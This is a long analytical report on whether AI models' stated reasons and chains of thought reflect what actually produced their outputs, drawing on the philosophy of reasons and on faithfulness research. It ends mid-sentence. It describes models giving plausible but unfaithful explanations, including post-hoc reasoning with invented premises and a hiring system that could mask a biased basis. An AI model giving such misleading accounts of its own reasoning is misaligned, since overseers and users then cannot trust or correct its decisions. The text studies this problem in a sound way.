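# Whether AI systems' stated reasons reflect the basis of their outputs

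## What it means for a stated reason to be the basis of an output

A stated reason is a consideration that a person or an AI system gives when explaining or defending an answer or action. Suppose a doctor enters the record of a 79-year-old patient with narrowed heart arteries into a language model, a program that writes text in reply to text, and asks whether to operate or treat with drugs. The model recommends drugs. When the doctor asks why, it cites the patient's age, which is then a stated reason for the recommendation.

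Whether the patient's age supports the recommendation is a medical question, which a cardiologist could answer without knowing that a model was involved. Whether the age produced the recommendation is a question about the model, and the answer depends on whether it would have recommended surgery for an otherwise identical patient of 49. A third question is whether citing the age helps this particular doctor. She typed it in herself, so a remark about the kidney results further down the record might have told her more. (The philosopher Daniel Fogal has an account of such choices, in which a speaker cites one fact to stand for a larger set.) The answers to these three questions can differ. Age might be an excellent reason for drugs, and worth mentioning, even though the output depended on the order in which the doctor listed the two options.

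### Reasons that favour, motivate and explain

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons from motivating reasons. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action or belief, whether or not it moves anyone. A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which someone acted or believed something. Suppose a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it, and may also be her motivating reason. But a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The reduction in obesity would still count in favour of the tax, but it would play no part in her decision.

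An explanatory reason is a fact that explains an action. It can differ from both the reason that favours the action and the reason that motivates the agent. Othello is motivated to kill Desdemona by her supposed infidelity. She has been faithful, so there is no infidelity to count in favour of killing her (if infidelity ever could). The fact that he believes she was unfaithful explains the killing.

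The model's reply about the patient's age is phrased as a motivating reason. It is hard to say whether anything inside a language model amounts to acting in light of a consideration, but the doctor doesn't need to settle that. She only needs to know the operative basis, which is what in fact produced the output, so that changing it would have changed the output. An operative basis need not be a reason for anything, and could be something like the order of the options.

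### Davidson's "because"

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the difficulty its modern form in a 1963 essay, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* illustrates it with a woman who has a reason to turn on the television, since her favourite show is about to start, but turns it on because she is lonely and wants company. The show would still justify what she did, and she could plausibly cite it as her reason. Davidson objected that an account of reasons purely as justifications cannot distinguish these two reasons, because it leaves out "the force of that 'because'". He held that the reason for which she acted is the one that caused her to act.

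Some philosophers reject the causal answer. In *Why are people often rational?*, Capraru imagines Amelie, who has reason to travel to Chicago to meet Carol and Steve separately, but goes only to meet Carol. Carl Ginet holds that the intention accompanying the trip singles out the Carol reason, whether or not it caused anything. George Wilson and Scott Sehon appeal to purposes that do not reduce to causes. Capraru grants that such replies meet Davidson's original challenge, but defends the causal view by arguing that if reasons have no causal power over actions, it is a staggering coincidence that people so often do what they have reason to do.

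Researchers studying language models can mostly set this dispute aside, because it is hard to establish an accompanying intention in a model without relying on its stated reasons, which are what is in doubt. The causal question can at least be tested. In Capraru's test for Amelie, if we remove only her reason to see Carol and leave her reason to see Steve, she stays at home, other things being equal. Nobody can replay a person's morning with and without that change. With a model, the doctor can open a fresh session and enter the same record with a different age.

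Causation may still not be enough. Speaks (2004), in lecture notes on *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, quotes a later example of Davidson's in which a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His wish caused the loosening, but he did not let go intentionally. Something comparable could happen with the patient's age. It might push the model towards drugs because the model internally links it to surgical risk, or only because it matches a handful of cases in the training data where the answer happened to be drugs. Age belongs to the operative basis either way, but "she is 79, which makes surgery riskier" would be a fair description of what happened only in the first case.

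### How a model produces answers and explanations

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, give the procedure in one line. Let S₀ be the user's input and M the model. Each time the model runs on the sequence so far, it yields one new token, which joins the end:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

The symbol ⊕ means "followed by". The cycle repeats until the text is complete. Choosing a token normally involves a random draw, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

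The formula applies in the same way to answers and explanations, which differ only in their order. The model may write "drugs" straight away, or it may first write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the final answer. That text is then part of the model's input when it writes the answer, so it can help cause the answer. The model writes a post-hoc explanation after the answer, once the recommendation and the doctor's "why?" have been added to the sequence. The explanation therefore cannot help cause that answer, though it may well affect what the model writes later in the conversation.

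Neither kind of text need describe the computation behind the answer. The model does a great deal of internal calculation to produce each token, but only the token enters the text. Traces of the original calculation may still be available when the model explains its answer because, as Levy and colleagues point out, its internal states for earlier text are identical each time it recomputes them (in practice, they are cached). But no step in the procedure makes the explanation draw on those traces. The model can continue the conversation just as smoothly with the reasons a cardiologist would typically give for treating a 79-year-old with drugs.

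Training a system to explain its decisions does not by itself ensure that the explanations are accurate. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) considered systems in which a separate component learns from example explanations to justify a decision already made. They observed that such a component learns to write convincing justifications, which are not guaranteed to be accurate about the decision.

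A chain of thought seems a better candidate for the basis of an answer, since the model produces the answer from a sequence that includes it. Levy and colleagues use an analogy to explain why this is not enough. You are in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds your memory resets, and in each interval you may read the board and add a single word. Only the board carries your work forward. But you might do several sums in your head and write down only the result, or use abbreviations that a visitor would misread. Their numerical version uses the Catalan numbers, 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, where a fixed rule computes each number from the earlier ones. A program needs the first five to reach 42, but a reader who sees them cannot tell what rule it used. The program could even add 10 to every number it writes, subtract 10 whenever it reads one, and still get the right result. These examples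 show that an answer can depend on text that doesn't describe how the answer was produced, though they don't show that any particular model works this way.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give another reason to expect a mismatch between a model's stated reasons and the basis of its output. Models run many calculations in parallel, but text presents steps one at a time, so a single narrative follows at most one of several routes to the answer. They acknowledge that the evidence for this comes mainly from smaller models.

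Users may not see the chain of thought itself. According to the survey of vendors' features in *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models show summaries instead of the raw text, and Anthropic's models can show the full text, a model-written summary or, by default on some models, nothing.

### How much the chain of thought contributes

A chain of thought can help cause an answer, but it does not always do so. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on four kinds of question with two possible answers. They recorded each model's internal activity just before the chain of thought began and looked for a pattern that would predict the final answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored at least 0.988 for every model on questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, and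 from 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Writing out the reasoning also helped most on logical deduction. With a chain of thought, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose from 65.4% to 89.6% on the logic questions, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on the anachronism questions.

The same researchers then replaced the chain of thought with three dots, which changed the answer in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task. When they instead inserted reasoning with a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer, more than half of the anachronism answers flipped in every model. The models therefore did not need the text to answer those questions, but it could still change their answers. In a further experiment, the researchers pushed the models' internal activity towards the wrong answer, and some of the resulting chains of thought contained invented premises that supported it, such as "Lionel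 Messi is a basketball player". Cox and colleagues call this sort of reasoning post-hoc because the answer is settled before the text begins. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, it comes before the final answer and can still change it.

Much larger models show a similar split. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They could read the final answer from the models' internal activity long before the text revealed it, especially on easy recall questions. On hard science questions that take several steps, they found what they call genuine reasoning. Stopping the models once the internal signal was clear cut token use by up to 80% on the easier test and 30% on the harder one, with similar accuracy.

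When the extra text helps, it may do so for reasons other than its meaning. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, let models solve problems they had previously failed to solve, apparently by allowing them to do more computation.

### Faithful, plausible and incomplete explanations

Most later work relies on Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision, which this report calls the operative basis. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting, since the judge has no reason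 to doubt it. Readers also can't tell which explanations are faithful just by reading them, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do that would not need the explanation.

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Barez and colleagues describe a model that reaches the correct diagnosis by copying the answer from similar training cases, then explains it with textbook medical reasoning. A doctor can check that reasoning and may find it helpful, but she cannot use it to predict how the model will do with a patient who merely resembles the wrong training case.

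An incomplete explanation is accurate but leaves out part of the basis of the output. If both the patient's age and her kidney results moved the model towards drugs, a reply that mentions only her age is incomplete. The same reply is unfaithful if her age made no difference and the order of the options decided the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that researchers often mistake incompleteness for unfaithfulness. They argue that turning widely distributed computation into a few sentences always loses something, and that an omission does not make the remaining sentences false. Some experiments plant a hint and check whether the model mentions it, and much of the argument over them is about whether leaving out the hint makes an explanation unfaithful or only incomplete.

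Barez and colleagues are stricter, counting an explanation as faithful only if it discloses all the critical causal factors, though they do not ask for every internal step. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, and they differ mostly on how much an explanation may omit before it misleads. That depends on what the listener wants to do with it. If the kidney results alone would have been enough to produce the answer, a doctor who hears only about age will wrongly expect a different answer for a younger patient. Barez and colleagues also require the reasoning to be sound, while conceding that a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. Soundness seems better treated separately, because it concerns whether the stated reason supports the answer, not whether it produced it. Faithfulness may also come in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation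 will be perfectly faithful and would rather ask whether it is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and task.

Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that different tests can lead to different conclusions. Many tests use a counterfactual input, which is a copy of a question with one or more details changed, such as the record with 49 in place of 79. Researchers then check whether the model's answer changes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses counterfactual heart-disease records in a related test. A second model reads the first model's explanation and tries to predict the first model's answer for a related patient. If the explanation is faithful, it should improve the prediction.

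Results from counterfactual inputs can be hard to interpret. A single changed answer may be due to the random draw, so the doctor would have to run each version several times. The rest of the record may also reveal the patient's age, for instance through a note that she retired fourteen years ago. An unchanged answer is even harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues report that models often have several internal routes to the same conclusion, so that when one is blocked another takes over. The details of a case can be redundant in the same way. If the patient's age and her kidney results would each have been enough for the model to recommend drugs, changing only one would not change the recommendation, so the doctor would have to change both.

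## The dance party: why the cited reason can change when nothing else does

The patient's age and her kidney results might each have been enough on its own for the model to recommend drugs. Other facts support a conclusion only in combination, so it is less obvious which one to name as the reason. Fogal, in *Reasons, Reason, and Context* (2016), examines a case of this kind, which he calls DANCE. Billy loves to dance, and there will be dancing at a party tonight that he hasn't heard about. You know all this and are discussing with a friend whether Billy should go.

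You could cite either the dancing or Billy's love of dancing as a reason for him to go to the party. But it would be odd to say that he has two reasons, the dancing and his love of it. Most of the people Fogal consulted felt that such remarks count something twice. (He doesn't report a survey, but readers can check the judgement against their own.) The party has one attraction for Billy, which is that he would get to do something he loves, and it depends on both facts.

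Philosophers already knew that a fact can be a reason in one situation and not in another where other facts differ. For example, the dancing would be no reason for Billy's sister to go if she hated dancing. In DANCE, however, only the conversation changes. Billy and the party stay the same, and so does the case for going, whichever fact you mention. You can cite his love of dancing as a reason, but once you have cited the dancing, you can't add his love of it as a further reason.

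The same thing happens with reasons for belief. In a case Fogal calls SMOKE, Sally opens a door and finds the hallway full of smoke. Someone explaining her grounds for believing there is a fire could cite the fact that she sees smoke or the fact, which she knows, that smoke is a sign of fire. Again, it would be wrong to say that she has two reasons. Unlike Billy, who was unaware of the party, Sally has all the relevant information, and her desires play no role. So the pattern does not depend on desires or on the person's ignorance.

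Now suppose that Billy earns a handsome fee for every dance party he attends. It is no longer odd to say that the dancing is a reason for him to go and his love of dancing is another. The fact that there will be dancing now supports going in two ways: for the money, given the fee, and for fun, given his tastes. There are two reasons because there are two separate lines of support, largely regardless of how many facts are involved. The same words were odd before, so the oddity can't lie in the sentence itself. Fogal therefore mostly asks when a claim about reasons is acceptable from a speaker who knows the relevant facts, rather than when it is true.

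### Amounts of reason and numbers of reasons

Fogal's explanation starts from grammar. "Reason" can be a count noun, as in "Julie has many reasons to lie", or a mass noun, as in "Julie has lots of reason to lie". The mass noun refers to an amount of support, and the count noun refers to the things that help explain that support.

Fogal compares "reason" and "reasons" with "light" and "lights". A candle is a light because it gives off light. You need to know what light is before you can say what makes something a light, so it wouldn't help to tell someone blind from birth that light is what lights give off. In the same way, he argues, a fact is a reason to do something because it helps explain why there is some reason to do it. Fogal admits that the comparison is not conclusive, because "reason" might be an exception among nouns of this type, but it makes sense of DANCE. There is a certain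 amount of reason for Billy to go, and you can't find out how much by counting the facts that someone might mention, because one weighty reason can outweigh five trivial ones.

If reasons are things that explain, they should usually be partial, as other explanations are. In Fogal's example, someone orders a triple espresso and, when a companion asks why, says that he is exhausted. This is a sensible answer, but exhaustion alone doesn't explain the order. He also wants to perk up and believes that a triple espresso will work, but he leaves this out because his companion can infer it.

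What he leaves out still belongs to the full explanation. Fogal therefore separates two senses of "explain". In one, an explanation consists of whatever relations hold between the facts, regardless of who is asking. In the other, which he calls pragmatic, an explanation is an answer that makes something intelligible to a particular person, given what she knows and wants to know. Fogal and Risberg, in *Explaining Normative Reasons*, describe this as the difference between what makes something the case and what makes sense of why it is the case. For example, the facts that make an action right might baffle someone who lacks the background, while a remark that only alludes to those facts might satisfy her.

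### Clusters and their representatives

A normative cluster, in Fogal's terminology, is a set of facts that bear on an action or attitude only in combination. If we simplify a little, Billy's cluster has two members:

{Billy loves to dance, there will be dancing at the party}

The cluster as a whole supports his going. People rarely recite a whole cluster, partly because it would take too long and partly because they don't know everything in it. They mention a fact or two, which Fogal calls representatives, to stand for the rest.

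Most real clusters are larger. Fogal and Worsnip, in *What the Cluster View Can Do for You*, ask why you should take your umbrella one morning. You need to leave the house, and it is raining. You have an important meeting, something bad might happen if you arrive in wet clothes, you don't want to get them wet, and an umbrella will keep them dry. None of these facts is much of a reason by itself. Rain doesn't give you a reason to carry an umbrella if you are staying home, and neither does the meeting if the day is dry. They think it would be silly to ask which fact is *the* reason. If the umbrella is also very stylish, that is a separate consideration, which you could properly count as a second reason.

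They add that people often cite something that follows from a cluster of facts but isn't one of them. "It will get you to your meeting dry" is a good answer, but it summarises the other facts and adds no support of its own. A stated reason may therefore be either part of the support or a summary of it.

To explain which facts people pick, Fogal proposes a norm called "Use Good Representatives". Under this norm, a speaker who attributes support to a cluster should cite facts that represent it well for the speaker's purposes. A good representative concisely gives the listener a lot of information about the cluster, either directly or by letting her work out the rest. Usually the best choices are the biggest difference-makers, the facts that would most affect the support if they changed and everything else stayed the same.

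Either the dancing or Billy's love of it is a good representative of the cluster at first. But once you have cited the dancing, your friend can fill in the rest, and his love of dancing has nothing left to represent. If you then cite it as another reason, she will assume that you have some other cluster in mind. The remark is fine in the case of the paid dancer because there is another cluster. You can also mention both facts as a single reason by saying that the dancing, together with Billy's love of it, is a reason for him to go. That is long-winded, but it doesn't suggest a second cluster.

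You can't choose between the two facts in DANCE by asking which one makes a difference, because the support disappears if you remove either one. The choice has to depend on the listener, so your mentioning the dancing doesn't show that it matters more than Billy's tastes.

### The same facts for different listeners

Suppose you are explaining why Billy has a reason to go to a party. Your friend has known Billy for years but hasn't heard about the party, so you would tell her that there will be dancing. Her flatmate has seen the invitation but has never met Billy, so you would tell him that Billy loves to dance. They hear different reasons, although Billy has exactly as much reason to go in both conversations. Similarly, if someone standing at the window with you asks why you are taking an umbrella, you will probably mention your meeting and not the rain, which they can already see.

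A representative can also fail because the listener lacks the rest of the cluster. Fogal and Worsnip discuss a case in which a waiter tells Lois that her fish contains salmonella. For most diners this would be an excellent reason not to eat it. But a renowned food scientist has told Lois that salmonella is harmless, and she reasonably believes him, so she can't tell from the waiter's remark why she shouldn't eat the fish. He would have done better to tell her that salmonella is dangerous. Finlay (2012) makes a similar point about ordinary explanations in *Explaining Reasons*. The fact that a prison fence is electrified explains why an escape plan will fail, but only to someone who knows that the plan involves climbing the fence.

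*Contextualism about Epistemic Reasons* (Fogal and Sylvan, 2017) gives a more quantitative example. In an imaginary world, only smokers with gene X get cancer, and 40% of them do. There are two isolated populations. In one, as everyone there knows, most people have the gene but few smoke. In the other, most people smoke but few have the gene. In the gene-rich population, it is more natural to cite smoking as a reason to think someone will get cancer, whereas in the other population it is more natural to cite the gene.

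Fogal and Sylvan attribute the change in the cited reason to the information people have, but in this example the evidential support changes too. Suppose the common trait occurs in 90% of people and the rare one in 10%, independently. If all you know about someone is that she smokes, her risk of cancer is 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% in the gene-rich population, but only 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% in the other. The average risk in both populations is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 3.6%, so learning that she smokes raises your estimate of her risk tenfold in the first population and barely changes it in the second.

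They give a better version in a note, which they credit to Jonathan Shaheen. It stays within the gene-rich population and concerns Jane, who has the gene and is known to smoke. A neighbour remarks that, although Jane smokes, he never expected her to get cancer. His companion replies that she also has gene X, which was a reason to expect it. Normally nobody there would mention the gene, since nearly everyone has it, but it is worth mentioning here because the smoking has already come up. Jane's risk given both facts was 40% throughout.

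Which reason it makes sense to cite also depends on the alternatives under discussion. An animal's stripes are a reason to believe it is a zebra if you are wondering whether it might be a horse, but they are a much poorer reason to cite if you are seriously considering whether it is a painted mule. Fogal and Sylvan leave open whether the claim about stripes becomes false in the mule conversation or only unhelpful.

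### The match and the oxygen

Fogal modelled much of his account on the philosopher Eric Swanson's 2010 work on causal language. When someone strikes a match and it lights, we normally say that the striking caused the flame, and treat the oxygen in the air as background. But if a match scrapes repeatedly against a surface in a vacuum and lights only when oxygen rushes in, we would say that the oxygen caused the flame, even though the flame needed both the striking and the oxygen in each case.

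The American philosopher David Lewis remarked in 1973 that what people call "the cause" of an event varies with the conversation. He set this aside because he wanted to know what it is to be *a* cause, one among many, and assumed that this question didn't involve favouring some causes over others. Swanson argued that it does, because the events we cite stand for whole chains of causes, so whether people will accept something as "a cause" also depends on what someone has already cited. Fogal makes a similar argument about reasons. We would expect "the reason" to vary with the conversation, since it implies a choice of the most important one, but DANCE shows that "a reason" varies too. Fogal thinks the parallel is natural because people cite both causes and reasons to explain something.

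### Could just one of the facts be the reason?

Some philosophers would say that only one of the facts about Billy is a reason, and that the other is a background condition. A background condition must hold for something else to be a reason, but it is not part of the reason. Fogal calls this the narrowing response. Mark Schroeder defended such a view in his 2007 book *Slaves of the Passions*, which also inspired DANCE. Schroeder's Ronnie, like Billy, loves to dance. His desire explains why the dancing is a reason for him to go to a party, but according to Schroeder the desire is not part of that reason.

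Schroeder's argument, as Fogal and Worsnip reconstruct it, starts from the premise that reasons are the kind of thing people ought to pay attention to when deciding what to do. But Ronnie would be somewhat self-absorbed if the thought of dancing left him unmoved until he remembered that he desired to dance. So his desire is not something he ought to pay attention to, and therefore it is not part of the reason.

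They reply that this depends on how we read the requirement to pay attention. If people must consider everything that belongs to a reason, the requirement is far too demanding, since Schroeder himself holds that there are weak reasons to do almost anything. If it means only that people *may* consider such things, the argument works only if it would be wrong for Ronnie to think about his desire. But surely he may think "I really want to dance!" while making up his mind, and this would be objectionable only if he thought about nothing else. Their reply seems right, but it shows only that the argument from deliberation fails, and someone might have other grounds for treating desires as background.

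Fogal raises a different difficulty. Anyone who denies that Billy's love of dancing is a reason for him to go has to explain why people naturally call it one. If they do so only because it is closely connected to the real reason, it should also be acceptable to say that his love of dancing is *not* a reason. In the conversation described, that sounds wrong, and the narrower view has to explain why.

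The problem is worse in SMOKE. Sally sees the smoke and knows that smoke is connected with fire, and it is hard to say why either of these should be the real reason for her belief and the other mere background. Fogal concedes that narrowing might work for DANCE. His case against it as a general explanation rests mostly on examples like SMOKE, where no desire is involved and neither fact is obviously more important.

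He allows that some facts in a cluster may provide the support while others only make it possible or alter its strength, but he claims that we can't tell which is which from what people cite. For example, if you are next to the President at a reception, a friend might reasonably tell you that being able to ask a question is a reason to ask one, though many philosophers deny that being able to do something is ever a reason to do it. Your being able to ask is worth mentioning because the chance is so rare, whatever role it plays in the support.

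### Could the reason be the whole combination?

The opposite approach, which Fogal calls coarsening, is to say that neither fact about Billy is a reason by itself. The reason is the combined fact that he loves to dance and there will be dancing. This explains why it is wrong to count two reasons, but it also makes nearly everything people ordinarily say about reasons false. For example, it would be false to say that the dancing is a reason for Billy to go, because it is only part of one.

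Defenders of coarsening can avoid this by introducing a technical term, perhaps "Reason" with a capital letter, for the whole combination. Fogal does not object, and says his own account could be developed this way, because it preserves the distinction he wants between what people cite and what provides the support. Cunningham largely takes this approach in *Factivism Defended*, treating the cat's hunger and the fact that it is her dinnertime as two components of one reason to feed her. Fogal and Worsnip think it is largely a matter of terminology whether "reason" refers to the cluster or to the facts people cite from it.

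*The Composition of Reasons* (2013) makes the related proposal that several reasons can compose a larger reason, which has their combined weight and is more fundamental than they are. If the parts are also reasons, the comparison with half a car no longer applies, but we still need to explain why it sounds wrong to say that Billy has two reasons.

### Could the oddity be a misleading suggestion?

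Perhaps it is strictly true, but misleading, to say that Billy has two reasons. Speakers often suggest things that they don't state. If you say that some of the guests have left, your listener will probably gather that others are still there. The philosopher Paul Grice called such suggestions implicatures, and noted that speakers can typically cancel them. You could add "in fact, they all have" without contradicting yourself. On this account, saying that Billy has two reasons merely suggests, falsely, that the dancing and his love of dancing each independently support his going.

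If so, it should be possible to cancel the suggestion, and Fogal knows of no way to do it. Suppose we say, "Billy has two reasons to go. There will be dancing, and he loves to dance, though I don't mean that either would count without the other." The last clause sounds like taking back the claim that there are two reasons. Cancellation does work in the zebra example, where someone can say that the stripes are a reason to think the animal is a zebra and then add that they are hardly decisive, since it might be a painted mule.

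The test doesn't show exactly what has gone wrong. Fogal places the fault on the border between what the words mean and how they are used, and compares it to presupposition failure, in which a sentence takes for granted something untrue (for example, "Sam has stopped smoking" when Sam never smoked). Fogal and Sylvan also leave the question open. Whether the fault lies in meaning or use, the fact that a speaker cites depends partly on the conversation, so it is not a direct guide to how the support is structured.

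### Finlay's background information

Stephen Finlay, another philosopher who takes reasons to be explanations, has a more formal account of how they depend on context. In Finlay (2020), *A "Good" Explanation of Five Puzzles about Reasons*, a reason to do something is an explanation of why doing it would be good in some way. Let *q* be the claim that it would be good for Billy to go, and let *B* be the background information that the audience takes for granted. A fact *p* is then a reason for him to go, relative to *B*, if

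*p* and *B* together entail *q*, but *p* ⊭ *q* and *B* ⊭ *q*

where ⊭ means "does not entail". Citing *p* takes it out of the background. So if the audience already knows everything that makes it good for Billy to go, the speaker can pick out any part of it and correctly call it a reason.

This handles the two acceptable remarks about Billy well. Whichever fact you cite, the dancing or his love of dancing, the other is in the background. The odd remark is more difficult. If the background can change halfway through a sentence, then each fact counts as a reason in turn, and the oddity needs another explanation. If the background must stay the same throughout, and leaves out both facts, then neither counts as a reason. That explains the oddity in DANCE, but gives the wrong result for the paid dancer. The paid dancer's love of dancing supports going only if there will be dancing, so it would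 not count as a reason for him either.

Finlay's account of the weights of reasons offers a better explanation. Suppose that it is raining and that the forecast predicted rain. Either fact is a reason to take your umbrella. But finding it will take a few minutes and make you late for work, and you judge this a slightly stronger reason to leave it behind. It would be absurd to change your mind because rain was also forecast. Both facts explain the same good, staying dry, so you can't add their weights. The same could be said of the two facts about Billy, since both explain the same good, an enjoyable evening.

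The simplest version of the cluster account also doesn't cover the forecast. The dancing and Billy's love of it give him a reason only together, but the rain and the forecast could each support taking an umbrella without the other, so they are not strictly members of a single cluster. Fogal allows for this by letting a fact represent a cluster that it doesn't belong to but is "otherwise related" to, and a forecast is related to the rain as evidence for it. This extension seems reasonable, but it leaves the notion of a representative rather loose.

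Maguire and Snedegar (2021) offer a rival account of overlapping reasons. They distinguish load-bearing reasons, which contribute separate weight to an option, from derivative reasons, which do not. The forecast would then still be a reason, but a derivative one. If the load-bearing reason for Billy to go is that he would enjoy himself, both facts in DANCE could be derivative as well. Cunningham acknowledges that the cluster view has yet to meet this challenge, and suggests that the best reply would be to find double-counting among load-bearing reasons too. But Maguire and Snedegar's account has trouble with ordinary speech. If derivative reasons really are reasons, Billy has at least two reasons to go, and it remains unclear why nobody would say so.

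Others doubt that ordinary speech shows what counts in favour of an action. Suikkanen, in *Reason-Statements as Non-Extensional Contexts*, declines to use linguistic evidence for this purpose, since ordinary speakers may not always use "reason" in the sense that interests philosophers. Fogal and Risberg also keep the ordinary and theoretical uses apart. This limits what DANCE can tell us about the ultimate nature of support. It matters less if we want to know how people choose what to say when asked why, since ordinary speech is then what we are studying.

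### From what supports an action to what moved someone

Everything so far concerns normative reasons. Billy hasn't heard about the party, so DANCE can't explain why he did anything. *Deflationary Pluralism about Motivating Reasons* (Fogal, 2018) extends the account to motivating reasons.

His main example is Gail, who sees a black-and-white striped animal at the zoo, recognises the pattern and concludes that it is a zebra. We can say that she believes this because the animal has stripes, or because zebras have stripes. Presenting these as two of her reasons would again be double-counting. Both facts belong to what Fogal calls an explanatory cluster, which explains a person's action or attitude only as a whole. The same norm applies, and speakers can again choose different facts to represent the cluster for different listeners.

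We can also choose whether to cite a fact, a belief or a goal. If Sasha leaves a picnic early, we might say she left because a storm was coming, because she thought a storm was coming, or in order to avoid the storm. Philosophers have argued over whether motivating reasons are facts or states of mind. Fogal thinks both sides are partly right, because these statements draw attention to different parts of one explanation. But if no storm was coming, we can't say she left because one was, and have to cite her belief instead.

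But an explanation of this kind also has to make sense of what Sasha did from her own point of view, and the beliefs and desires it involves must have been operative, which means in part that they helped explain her leaving. It makes no sense to give the storm as her reason if she didn't know it was coming. The speaker has some freedom to choose which relevant fact to mention but, as Fogal points out, cannot choose which facts are relevant. If Sasha knew about the storm but left only to catch a train, she is like Davidson's lonely woman at the television, and it is false that she left because a storm was coming.

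Two people can also truthfully give the same reason when very different things moved them. Fogal and Worsnip discuss an example from the philosopher Keshav Singh, in which a surgeon named Jack sees a snake bite a stranger and cuts near the wound to drain the venom. This is the right thing to do, but Jack does it only because he finds draining venom interesting. Another surgeon might make the same cut to save the stranger's life. Both could truthfully say that they did it to let the venom out. Jack's stated reason stands for a cluster that includes his curiosity, while the other surgeon's stands for one that includes the stranger's survival. If both knew that draining the venom wouldn't help the stranger, Jack would still have his reason to cut, but the other surgeon would not.

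## An AI adviser's recommendation: a report of its basis or a justification for the listener

The two surgeons' actual reasons would matter more to someone who had to decide whether to take their advice. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, imagine Herbert, a human resources manager who is filling an important management post with the help of a system that ranks applicants. He reviews the top ten applications himself and places April, a Black woman, among the best three, but the system doesn't.

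Herbert has good but inconclusive reasons to doubt the system's low ranking of April. She has more relevant experience than most of the others, great grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and some experience of working abroad. But a trustworthy watchdog has accredited the system, though Herbert knows that such systems can have hidden bugs or biases. The system may be marking April down because she is a Black woman. Or it may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs, in which case qualifications that would each be a reason to hire her are together a reason not to. Herbert sees the same ranking either way. According to Baum and colleagues, whatever he decides without an explanation will be arbitrary.

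Herbert could side with whichever of them has the better track record, but the two records may be equally good, and it is hard to establish how often anyone has picked the best applicant for a job. Even rare disagreements matter, because there is little point in having the system if he can use its advice only when it matches what he already thinks.

### What Herbert needs a reason for

Herbert needs to compare the system's reasons with his own to find where they differ. The difference may be about the facts, such as how much experience April has, or about how those facts bear on hiring her. Baum and colleagues imagine that April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university. The system treats the bribe as cancelling the credit for a Yale degree, and also as a sign that April lacks integrity. Herbert, who in this version has low moral standards, agrees that it cancels the credit but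 likes the idea of hiring someone from a rich, well-connected family. To resolve the disagreement, he has to know which facts the system relied on, whether each counted for or against April, and how strongly.

Suppose he asks why April ranked so low, and the system replies that applicants like her rarely stay long. He can check this answer against the company's personnel records and weigh it himself, which would be worth doing even if it had nothing to do with the ranking. He can also take the answer as a sign that the system noticed something he missed, and trust the ranking more. That makes sense only if staff turnover was part of the basis for the ranking. If April's race produced the ranking, the remark about turnover could be true and relevant without explaining why she ranked low.

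Herbert most needs to know the basis of a recommendation when that basis is bad. Baum and colleagues point out that a system can discriminate through innocent-looking details, such as April's university, hobbies and postcode. If the system reported that these details had been crucial, Herbert might notice that the university is a historically Black one and become suspicious. But a system that answers "why?" with the best available case for its ranking will leave the postcode out, because a postcode is a terrible reason to reject anyone.

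Herbert's "why?" could mean either why he should reject April or why the system ranked her low. An honest human adviser can usually answer both questions at once, because the reasons she gives are the ones that persuaded her. Nobody can assume that the reasons an AI adviser gives are the ones that produced its ranking.

### An argument from who is listening

People choose which fact to cite partly to suit the listener, as when you tell Billy's old friend about the dancing and the friend's flatmate about Billy's tastes. One might argue from this that an AI adviser's stated reason is a poor guide to what produced its advice:

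1. Which fact a speaker cites as the reason depends partly on the listener.
2. The operative basis of a recommendation does not depend on who asks about it afterwards.
3. So the cited fact can differ between two listeners while the operative basis stays the same.
4. If the cited fact were always the whole operative basis, it could not differ in this way.
5. So it is a mistake to read the cited fact straight off as the operative basis.

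The evidence for the first premise comes from research on people. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain things, reports that social expectations shape their explanations, and recommends human explanation as a starting point for designing AI systems that explain themselves. Baum and colleagues also want explanations to suit the recipient's aims and background knowledge. Designers may well, then, build systems whose explanations depend on the listener. Language models also learn from vast numbers of explanations that people wrote for particular audiences, so they have probably picked up the habit, though this is inferred rather than measured.

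The second premise holds for post-hoc explanations but needs more care with a chain of thought, which may help cause the answer. An adviser may also consider the listener when it makes the recommendation. Facts about the listener are then part of the operative basis, but only as they stood when the system gave its advice.

The argument seems sound, but the conclusion is modest. It rules out treating the cited fact as the whole basis, and leaves open whether the cited fact is part of it. Let *O* be the set of considerations that produced the recommendation, *N* the set of considerations that count in favour of it, and ℓ the listener. Let *c* be a rule for choosing the most useful thing to tell that listener. A selective speaker cites

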